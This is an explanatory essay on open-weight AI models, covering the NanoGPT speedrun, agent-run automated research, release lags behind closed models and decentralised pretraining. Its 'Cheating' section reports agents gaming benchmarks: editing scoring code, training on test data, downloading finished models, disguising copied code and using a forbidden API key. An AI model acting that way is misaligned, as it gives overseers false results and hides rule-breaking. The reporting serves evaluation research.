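A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A value of 0.9 ends at 0.68 and a value of 0.01 at 0.70. A few matrix multiplications bring strengths that differed by a factor of 90 to within 5% of one another. Jordan reported that Muon needed less memory and about a third less data than Adam, the usual optimizer, and added under 2% to the running time.

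Jordan and others had worked out many of the idea's details in an earlier speedrun on small images. The polynomial method came from a draft paper that Jeremy Bernstein, who shares the credit for the Muon record, had sent them.

Muon first had to work on bigger models. Jordan scaled the October 2024 version of the speedrun up to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. The scaled-up version matched that model on HellaSwag for $233, 2.5 times cheaper than Karpathy's baseline at $576. At the original size, the same version was at least 3.4 times faster than the baseline. One comparison measures cost and the other speed, but they suggest that much, though not all, of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in size.

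Moonshot then used Muon to train Kimi K2, which came out in July 2025, nine months after the Muon record, and is about 8,000 times the size of the speedrun's model. Z.ai, another Chinese lab, used Muon for GLM-4.5. Volunteers had found an improvement to pretraining that mattered at the largest scale, which the LLaMA fine-tuners never did, though a funded lab had to pay for the run that proved it.

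### Records that may not transfer

The rules do not require contributors to test their records on larger models, so there is no list of techniques that failed to scale to compare with Muon's success. Jordan agreed with critics that some techniques were unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, and gave the softcap as an example. The softcap contributed to record 9 and was the only change in record 18, which cut the time by 5%. Jordan may have been too pessimistic about it, since it came from Gemma 2, whose models are far larger than the speedrun's.

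Other records look specific to the speedrun. One of the 2025 changes removed part of the first layer, which saved about 1.5 seconds. That may be worthwhile for a tiny model that trains for three minutes but not for one that trains for three months. Much of the engineering work was tailored to one kind of machine. A company that already has its own fast attention code would gain nothing from FlexAttention.

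Speedrunners also optimise one number on one sample of text. A change that lowers the loss there might not improve reasoning or programming, and the speedrun wouldn't reveal that.

### A test that costs about a dollar

A three-minute run on eight GPUs uses 0.4 GPU-hours, which costs $1.20 if a GPU rents for $3 an hour. Testing 50 ideas with ten runs each would cost about $600. The same 500 runs at the size of LLaMA-7B would take 41 million GPU-hours.

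This low price largely explains why stacking worked here. When strangers merged their LoRAs, nobody had checked whether the updates worked together. A speedrunner adds a change to the current record and runs the full training, so a change that conflicts with earlier ones fails to set a record. Contributors also share code, which anyone can read and edit, rather than finished weights, which have to be accepted or rejected whole.

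The test must be trustworthy as well as cheap. Jordan fixed the hardware and the text and required a statistical test. He also tightened the timing rules when contributors found a compiler setting that cut about three seconds from the measured time by adding 25 minutes of untimed preparation. People could then build on a record without knowing anything about the person who set it. These conditions also suit a program that proposes changes by itself.

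### Agents run the loop

In March 2026 Karpathy published autoresearch, a small program in which an AI agent runs experiments. The agent edits a single file of training code for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and checks its score on held-out text. It keeps the change if the score improves. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

*Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that agents made 110 changes to Karpathy's nanochat project in 12 hours, lowering its loss without slowing training. The time nanochat needed to train a model of GPT-2's quality had also fallen from three hours to two, but over a month, so the agents' 12 hours of work can explain only part of that drop. Karpathy argued that agents could work on any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" (Fortune, 2026), and that the next step was for many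 agents to collaborate like a research community.

A community version of autoresearch reached a loss of 0.9372 bits per byte (lower is better). Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports 0.9109 for the company's own system, which corresponds to reaching the community's score 1.3 times faster. Recursive's stated reasons for choosing such tasks are close to the argument above: they have clear measures and little random variation, and the company can harden the tests against cheating.

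Recursive's system cut the speedrun time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, or 2.8%. Four earlier records, from late 2025 and early 2026, are each credited to an AI agent and a human. One of those agents noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug people had missed for months. Since humans share the credit and nobody has said how many attempts failed, these records don't show what the agents could do alone.

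*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week experiment by Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models. Two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, worked on a track where contributors try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps and may change only the optimizer and related settings. Both models are closed. The agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours on some 10,000 runs, and Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

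The agents were good at combining and tuning known methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new for one stage of the project, neither agent improved on the baseline. Much of the winning entry came from optimizer variants that human contributors had recently posted. Between stages, the human record moved ahead of the agents' best result, and the agents caught up after restarting with more context.

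Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to stop an agent breaking the rules. Claude Code kept stopping to ask for directions and sat idle for about 22 hours of its first session. Codex kept going but could spend hours on the same few settings. Both tended to add components and seldom tried removing any. One thorough round of removals improved the agents' record by about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

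Prime Intellect then ran a larger comparison of 18 models, with 153 runs that each used eight H200 GPUs. The runs lasted up to eight days, according to its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The table shows step counts from its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* for some of the best entries.

| Model | Weights | Steps, after 24 hours | Steps, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 3,010 | 2,726 |
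| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 3,045 | 2,920 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 3,125 | 2,930 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 3,180 | 3,018 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 3,160 | 3,042 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did nearly as well as Opus 5 and better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but was far behind Fable 5. It scored 2,930 in a program called prime-agent and 2,974 in Kimi Code, so the software around the model matters too. Claude Code had also scored 2,930 in May. Prime Intellect had published its agents' notes and settings by then, and a later model could have benefited from them.

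In a July talk, *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026), machine-learning researcher Elie Bakouch suggested that the speedrun could train models as well as test them, by rewarding a model whenever it beats the last record. DeepSeek trained R1 on the same principle, rewarding correct answers that a program could check.

### PostTrainBench

Post-training is closer to what outsiders did with LLaMA. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a small base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100. The agent gets no starter code or data. It can search the web and choose any method, but it may not train on the test questions or swap in a different model. Four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven tests make 28 tasks, each costing up to about $30 in GPU time.

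The overall score is a weighted average. Each test's weight is one divided by the score gap between the base models and their developers' own instruction-tuned versions, so tests on which human teams improved scores only slightly count for more. AIME mathematics counts about three times as much as function calling, where the model must write a correct request to software.

The March scores in the table come from Rank and colleagues. The November ones are from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which uses the same tasks.

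| | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | Claude Opus 4.6, 23.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 36.2% |
| Second closed model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.6% | Claude Opus 4.8, 32.9% |
| Best open-weight model | GLM-5, 13.9% | Kimi K3, 32.0% |
| Second open-weight model | Kimi K2.5, 10.3% | GLM-5.2, 31.7% |
| Developers' own versions | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Base models, untrained | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The best closed agent's lead over the best open-weight one shrank from 9 points to 4 in eight months. Some of the March gap may have come from the software used to run the models. The open-weight models ran in OpenCode, a general-purpose program, while most of the closed ones ran in their developers' own programs. GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score fell from 19.7% to 7.7% when the team moved it to OpenCode. But the software can't explain the whole gap, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also ran in OpenCode and came second.

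Much of the early gain came from elicitation, because base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models scored 18.1% without any training, only 5 points below the best agent in March. They expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching format and instruction-following, and thought that going further would take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods. The November scores are just above 30%.

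Agents have beaten human teams on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling test, compared with 67% for Google's version. But the agent was training for that one test, while Google was training a general assistant.

Better software can raise an open-weight agent's score without changing its weights. *TrainExplorer* describes a system that lets the agent choose methods from a library of over 300 research papers and change only one part of the training at a time, so it can tell which changes helped. With this system, GLM-5.2 rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, above GPT-5.6 Sol in its ordinary setup. GLM-4.7, which had gained nothing over the untrained base models in March, scored 33.4% with another group's tool for generating training data. These gains cost little and are available to anyone who has the weights.

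### Cheating

The agents repeatedly undermined the reliability of this test. In early trials, Codex edited the scoring software to inflate its results, and Claude downloaded an instruction-tuned model when it was supposed to train one. Rank and colleagues then rewrote the instructions and had a language model inspect each run. Any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

The inspection still produced 23 flags for contamination, spread over five agents.

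| Agent | Weights | What the inspection found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 12 flags in 84 runs, mostly on HumanEval; once renamed copied functions, apparently to hide them |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Closed | Trained on the function-calling test itself, which is published under the label "train" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | None |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | Copied test material on four tests; once submitted Alibaba's finished model as its own work |
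| MiniMax M2.5 | Open | Trained on all 448 GPQA questions, repeated ten times |

Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags for cheating, so cheating wasn't limited to weak agents that had run out of ideas. GPT-5.1 Codex Max also used an OpenAI key to generate training data, several hours after acknowledging that it wasn't allowed to. Rank and colleagues suspect the rule had dropped out of the model's working memory by then.

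The inspector can flag honest work or miss cheating, so some cheating probably went unnoticed. Agents can also write test questions into their training data and call them synthetic examples, which is much harder to detect than a changed scoring file. An outsider running this loop on a laptop or a rented server would also have to check for cheating, or risk keeping "improvements" that were only memorised answers.

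### Research questions without a score

Many research questions have no number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about how far developers can control a language model's persona, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 in model credits and further credits for GPUs, and had to write a paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed Claude's papers.

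The agent did all the engineering. It surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Staff helped with logistics, including a bug in the surrounding software. They also gave the agent an extra day and asked it to rewrite its drafts more clearly. Before the runs, 9 of 11 colleagues who answered a survey question expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix.

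The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agent's starting hypotheses were sensible and close to their own first ideas. But the agent tested those ideas on small, hand-made datasets, gave up on them quickly and presented the weak negative results as findings. In the persona project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It finished both projects with more than half of its model credits unspent.

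The agent also had reviews from other AI systems. Its own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of rethinking the experiments, as it needed to. Kirgis and colleagues reran one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures. They didn't try an open-weight model.

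Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Blind reviewers might have judged the papers more favorably, but probably not enough to accept them, since the papers also exceeded the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with newer models.

In both the speedrun and the paper projects, an agent could write the code, run the experiments and read the results. On the speedrun, it could tell within minutes from a measured number whether to keep a change. In the paper projects, it had to judge for itself whether an experiment was good enough to settle anything, and it judged poorly. If an AI reviewer could make that judgment reliably, open-ended research would become more like the speedrun, and companies could train agents on the reviewer's verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues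 couldn't tell whether their AI reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

They also don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much is improving a well-defined score. If most of it is the second kind, agents that can only improve a score could already do much of it.

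## Base-model releases and the lag behind closed models

An agent that improves a model has to start from weights somebody has already paid to train. Kimi K3 nearly kept up with the closed models on the speedrun, but Moonshot had paid for K3's pretraining. The community's prospects therefore depend on how often a few companies release base models and how good those models are.

The table lists the main releases up to spring 2026. The figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of mid-2024, scores 130. Training compute is in units of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The last column is the difference between the model's score and that of the best closed model available to customers on the day the weights came out.

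| Model | Weights released | Who paid | Licence | Training compute | ECI | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | Meta | Non-commercial | 0.55 | 109 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | Meta | Some restrictions | 0.81 | 113 | 13 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Mistral (France) | Unrestricted | – | 111 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Meta | Some restrictions | 38 | 129 | 1 |
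| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | Alibaba | Unrestricted | 7.8 | 129 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek | Some restrictions | 3.3 | 133 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | DeepSeek | Unrestricted | 3.5 | 140 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Moonshot | Some restrictions | 3.0 | 141 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | OpenAI | Unrestricted | 4.9 | 141 | 7 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Z.ai | Unrestricted | – | 147 | 9 |
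| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Moonshot | Unrestricted | – | 152 | 6 |

Llama 3.1 405B took about 69 times as much compute to train as LLaMA-65B. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth as much compute, so a strong base model has become much cheaper to make. But it is still expensive, as DeepSeek put V3's final training run at 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and staff costs.

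### What moved the open-weight record

Until the end of 2024, the best open-weight score rose almost only when somebody released a new base model. By Epoch's scores, about a dozen models held the record from LLaMA-65B to DeepSeek-V3, and all but one came from a new pretraining run. The exception was Stable Beluga 2, a fine-tune of Llama 2 70B that Stability AI released two days after the base model.

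The pattern changed between January 2025 and April 2026, when the record rose from 133 to 152 and every model that set a new record was an update of an existing model.

| New record | Date | ECI | Built from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.9 | DeepSeek-V3, a month old |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | May 2025 | 142.2 | The same base |
| Qwen3-235B, July thinking version | July 2025 | 145.8 | Qwen3, three months old |
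| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | DeepSeek-V3, with some further pretraining |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | Kimi K2, with much further pretraining |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | GLM-5, two months old |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Apparently Kimi K2.5 |

New base models in this period often scored slightly below the record at release. Kimi K2 scored 140.6, compared with 142.2 for the May version of R1, and GLM-5 scored 146.6, compared with 148.2 for Kimi K2.5. Their developers kept training them until the models overtook the previous leader.

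The open frontier therefore does move between base-model releases, through the work of the companies that own the base models. Z.ai has been the most explicit about this. When it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compared how well models find software bugs. It found that GLM-5.1 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus, while GLM-5, with the same base, did worse, and Iozzo concluded that post-training mattered more than architecture.

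In principle, outsiders could have made these gains, since the weights of V3, K2 and GLM-5 were public. But they had less computing power and data than the labs and, in most cases, less experience with models of that size. A lab also starts months earlier, because it has the base model before anyone else.

### Outside derivatives and the developers' own versions

Few tests compare a community derivative with the developer's own tuned version, and these four are among the better ones. Epoch AI lists several derivatives that were popular in 2024, such as Nous Research's Hermes 2 Theta and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3, but does not give them an index score.

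| Starting model | Test | Developer's version | Best outside version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | MMLU | 68.9% (Meta) | 63.9%, the best of eight fine-tunes in the QLoRA experiments |
| Llama 2 70B | ECI | 113.1 (Meta) | 116.4 (Stable Beluga 2) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on R1's reasoning | AIME 2024 | 51.3% (DeepSeek) | 52.7% (Hugging Face) |
| Gemma-3-4B | Function calling | 67% (Google) | 89%, by an AI agent in PostTrainBench |

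Different teams ran the two MMLU tests, so differences in their settings may explain part of that gap. The index score for Llama 2 70B pools results from the base model and the chat version, and the uncertainty ranges for Llama 2 and Stable Beluga 2 overlap. The AIME scores differ by less than one question. Function calling is the only area where an outside version clearly scores higher, and that agent was trained for a single test.

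Stable Beluga 2 is a doubtful example of community work because Stability AI, which released it, was a company with large investors. Outsiders could match a developer's post-training on models of up to 70 billion parameters, at least while developers did little post-training themselves. Nobody seems to have published a derivative of DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2 that is better overall than the lab's own next version.

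### Post-training measured in pretraining compute

A fine-tune that adds three points to a score is hard to compare with a pretraining run that costs ten times as much. In December 2023, Tom Davidson and three colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It measures how much more training compute the original model would have needed to improve by the same amount.

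Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 50 on a test and one trained with 10²⁵ scores 60. Ten times the compute is then worth 10 points. If fine-tuning raises the smaller model's score to 57, the gain is worth

10^(7/10) ≈ 5

times the compute, even if the fine-tuning itself cost almost nothing.

Davidson and his colleagues surveyed published results on five kinds of technique: teaching a model to use tools, better prompts, programs that guide the model through a task, choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. Most improved performance by as much as increasing the original training compute more than fivefold would have, and some by as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They concluded that many people could improve a frontier model, which would make the improvements hard to govern.

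These estimates came from other people's papers and were based on the tasks where each technique helped. Teaching a model to use a calculator, for example, would greatly improve its scores on arithmetic but not on history. The figures for broad tests are lower. On MMLU, the best QLoRA fine-tune added 9.4 points to LLaMA-7B, while moving up to LLaMA-13B, which took about twice the compute, added 11.8. The fine-tune was therefore worth about 1.7 times the compute. At 65 billion parameters, the best fine-tune added 0.5 points, worth about 1.07 times the compute.

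Epoch's scores allow a similar calculation for later models. Ten times the compute added about 15 points to the index score in the Llama 2 family and about 9 in the Llama 3.1 family. The table applies both rates to give a range.

| Change | Who paid | Points gained | Equivalent to multiplying compute by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B to Stable Beluga 2 | Stability AI | 3.2 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 3.3 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
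| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | DeepSeek | 6.7 | 2.8 to 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13.3 | 8 to 30 |

The true uncertainty is wider than these ranges, because the index scores are uncertain by several points and the Llama rates may not fit DeepSeek's models. R1 also writes much longer answers than V3, so part of its gain comes from extra compute at each use. Still, a year of work on DeepSeek-V3 clearly gained far more than the extra training compute would explain. Epoch estimates that V3.2 took only about 27% more total compute than V3.

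Davidson's general claim about the value of post-training looks right, and even understated for the best-funded labs. His expectation that many actors would capture that value has less support. The community's clearest broad gain is equivalent to using about twice the compute, and companies that owned the base models made the larger gains.

### How to measure a lag

The length of the lag depends on the date from which one counts back and on what counts as matching a closed model's score.

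On 28 May 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch's index was Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5, on 18 November 2025. By this strict rule the lag was 191 days. But the two-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so K2.6 may well be as good as Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch AI allows for this by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model comes out ahead of a closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counts it as having caught up. The average lag across each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 is four months under this rule and six months under the strict one. The average difference in scores is 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

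An earlier Epoch AI estimate, published in October 2025 and covering models since January 2023, put the average lag at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. That interval includes the later estimate of four months, and the earlier method averaged over score levels while the later one averages over days, so the two estimates are weak evidence that the gap widened. The gap also varied widely around these averages. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model from its release until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later.

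Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to measure how far each open-weight model lagged behind closed models. He measured the time from the first day customers could use a closed model with at least the same score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Model | Weights public | Lag at release | Closed model released on the matching day |
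|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

An open-weight model's lag is shortest at release. It then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was already 93 days behind on 3 December. If a lab released a model every 100 days and each was 64 days behind on arrival, the average lag would be about 64 + 50 = 114 days. Epoch's averages include this waiting time but Raschka's release figures do not, which explains some of the difference between them.

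The lag is a poor guide to the size of the remaining gap. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points on the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Amazon Ergo had 323. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. If closed labs hold back their strongest models for months, the true lag is longer than outsiders can measure.

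### Why the estimates disagree

The same model can look close to the frontier on one test and far behind on another. *WeirdML* consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model must write code that works on unfamiliar data. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 on these tasks, more than a year after GPT-4's release. By the summer of 2025, 11 months after o1-preview's release, no open-weight model had matched o1-preview on WeirdML, although R1 had matched it on the Progress Index after four months.

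WeirdML's questions are private, and open-weight models generally seem to lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. A 2026 comparison of eight private and nine public benchmarks set score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each threshold. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, so the public benchmarks understated the gap almost twofold. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

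Developers of open-weight models probably train harder on tasks that resemble public tests, or fail to remove test questions from their data. Epoch AI gives the same reason why its own four-month estimate may be too short. However, some of the difference may come from how private tests are run. To keep the questions secret, testers send them to independent companies that host open-weight models, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to much of one of the private mathematics tests, which could have made closed models look better. The comparison also relied on judgement, because few benchmarks had tested every important model. The pattern did not appear in version 5 of the Intelligence Index, where Kimi's largest deficits were on public tests.

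Estimates of the lag on cyberattacks are useful because government institutes ran their own tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or analysing a program. Opus 4.6 was released four months before GLM-5.2. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 performed more like Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. The main simulation has 32 steps across a corporate network and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

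Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months on AISI's tests, so the gap had since narrowed. AISI thought its setup probably understated the open-weight models' capabilities slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. It also warned that the result cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large gains that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

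The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks and comparable overall to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. That puts GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall, contrary to the usual assumption that open-weight models lag most on cyber.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch's cyber index. If Epoch counted back from October, that figure includes the two months since GLM-5.3 came out, and the lag at release was closer to AISI's estimate. In September, Epoch reported a seven-month lag on reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

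| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a strict rule |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
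| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, on the day of release | 64 to 175 days |

The best open-weight model usually seems to be three to seven months behind closed models on tests, and is probably further behind on work unlike any public test.

Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon paid to train the models in the table above or in the tests behind the estimates, so no estimate measures how far behind the community is. A shorter lag therefore shows that companies such as Moonshot have become faster at catching up with companies such as Anthropic, but not that hobbyists have. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched frontier performance within a year, but companies had pretrained those models too.

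### Who pays, and what happens when they stop

Companies have different reasons for giving away models that cost millions to develop. Meta earns its money from advertising, and Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing models cost the company little because selling access to them was not its business. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform. Alibaba and Amazon rent out computing, and customers who use an open model need computers to run it on. The hedge fund High-Flyer financed DeepSeek. Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral sell access to their own models, and free weights help lesser-known companies win users.

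OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and two days later launched GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher. The timing suggests that OpenAI gave away a model it did not expect to compete with GPT-5.

Each of these motives can change. Meta had released the weights of every major Llama model, but the last generation, Llama 4, did no better in April 2025 than DeepSeek-V3 had four months earlier. On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which customers could use only through Meta's service. Epoch AI scores it at 155.1. The best open-weight model that day was GLM-5.1, at 149.9, and the best closed one was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7. If Meta had released Muse Spark's weights, the best open model would have been about 3 points behind the best closed one instead of 8, a bigger difference than any derivative listed above made.

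Meta still releases some open-weight models. The Hindustan Times reported in August 2026 that Meta had released a new one, Muse Glimmer. Meta now seems to decide case by case whether to publish a model's weights, as Alibaba already did. Alibaba sells its largest models, such as Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max, only through its service, but publishes the weights of smaller ones.

MiniMax released M2.5 in February 2026 with no significant restrictions, but allowed only non-commercial use of M2.7 a month later. DeepSeek and Moonshot have loosened their licences since 2025. Non-commercial licences discourage the start-ups that do much of the serious work on derivatives, though the LLaMA leak showed that they do not stop hobbyists from experimenting.

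Labs have also begun to sell models before releasing their weights. AISI could not include Kimi K3 in its July tests because Moonshot had promised the weights only for the end of the month. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November, so 12 of that model's 64 days of lag came from Moonshot's choice of release date rather than a difference in ability. A 12-day delay hardly matters, but every extra day would add a day to the lag, however good the model.

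The supply of leading open-weight models is also concentrated in China. In December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If Chinese labs had kept their weights private, open models would have been about twice as far behind.

### Pretraining over the internet

The community would depend less on these companies if it could pretrain a competitive base model itself, using computers in many places. Slow connections between those computers make this difficult, because GPUs that train one model together normally combine their updates after every step. For a model with 10 billion 32-bit parameters, each update is 40 GB, which takes more than five minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, compared with a fraction of a second inside a data centre.

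Prime Intellect, which later ran the speedrun experiments with agents, used two methods to cut the traffic between sites by a factor of up to 400 when it trained INTELLECT-1 in late 2024. Each site trained its own copy of the model for about 100 steps before the sites averaged their changes, and they sent those changes with 8 bits per number instead of 32. About 30 contributors supplied up to 112 H100 GPUs on three continents to train the 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens.

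Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so INTELLECT-1 needed about 0.06 × 10²⁴ operations, more than LLaMA-7B and less than LLaMA-13B. Its base model's MMLU score of 37.5% was also between LLaMA-7B's 35.1% and LLaMA-13B's 46.9%. DeepSeek-V3, released a month later, used about 55 times as much compute and scored 88.5% after post-training.

Later projects have been larger. In 2025 Nous Research announced that it would train a 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, which would take about as much compute as gpt-oss-120b, but this is weak evidence until someone tests the finished model. In March 2026 Covenant-72B's developers reported that they had pretrained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens using volunteers' machines, and that it roughly matched Llama 2 70B. That run took slightly less compute than LLaMA-65B had three years earlier.

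| | Late 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest decentralised run (10²⁴ operations) | 0.06 (INTELLECT-1) | 0.48 (Covenant-72B) |
| A leading open-weight model | 3.3 (DeepSeek-V3) | 9.7 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
| Ratio | 55 | 20 |

The ratio fell from 55 to 20 in 16 months. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and a model's quality also depends on data and methods, where DeepSeek is ahead. Even so, decentralised pretraining started from a very low base and is growing faster than the open frontier.

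Prime Intellect's choices suggest that training on scattered computers does not yet offer an independent route to a strong model. For INTELLECT-2, in 2025, the company used scattered computers only for reinforcement learning on Alibaba's QwQ-32B. For INTELLECT-3, released that November, it used 512 GPUs in one cluster and started from the base model of GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai had paid to pretrain.

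## Redundancy and concentration on Hugging Face

Companies pay to pretrain the base models, and the community then modifies them. The number of derivatives overstates how many separate attempts the community has made to improve these models. Alibaba claims that its Qwen models alone have more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026), but many only repackage Alibaba's weights, and others probably run much the same recipe on much the same data. The fewer separate attempts there are, the less likely it is that some will be very good by chance alone.

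### Family trees built from tags

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied all 1.86 million models that were public on Hugging Face at the time. Uploaders can tag a model to identify its parent and indicate whether it is a fine-tune, a quantized copy, an adapter such as a LoRA, or a merge. The study used these tags to link the models into family trees, each with a base model at the root.

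IBM's Granite 3.1 has a small tree of 147 models. The base model has 18 direct children, of which 13 are quantized copies and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own.

The ten largest families all grew along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off, as new products often do. Hugging Face (2026) reported that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so the curves probably flatten because people move on to a newer base model. People could also be running out of ideas, and upload counts don't show which explanation is right.

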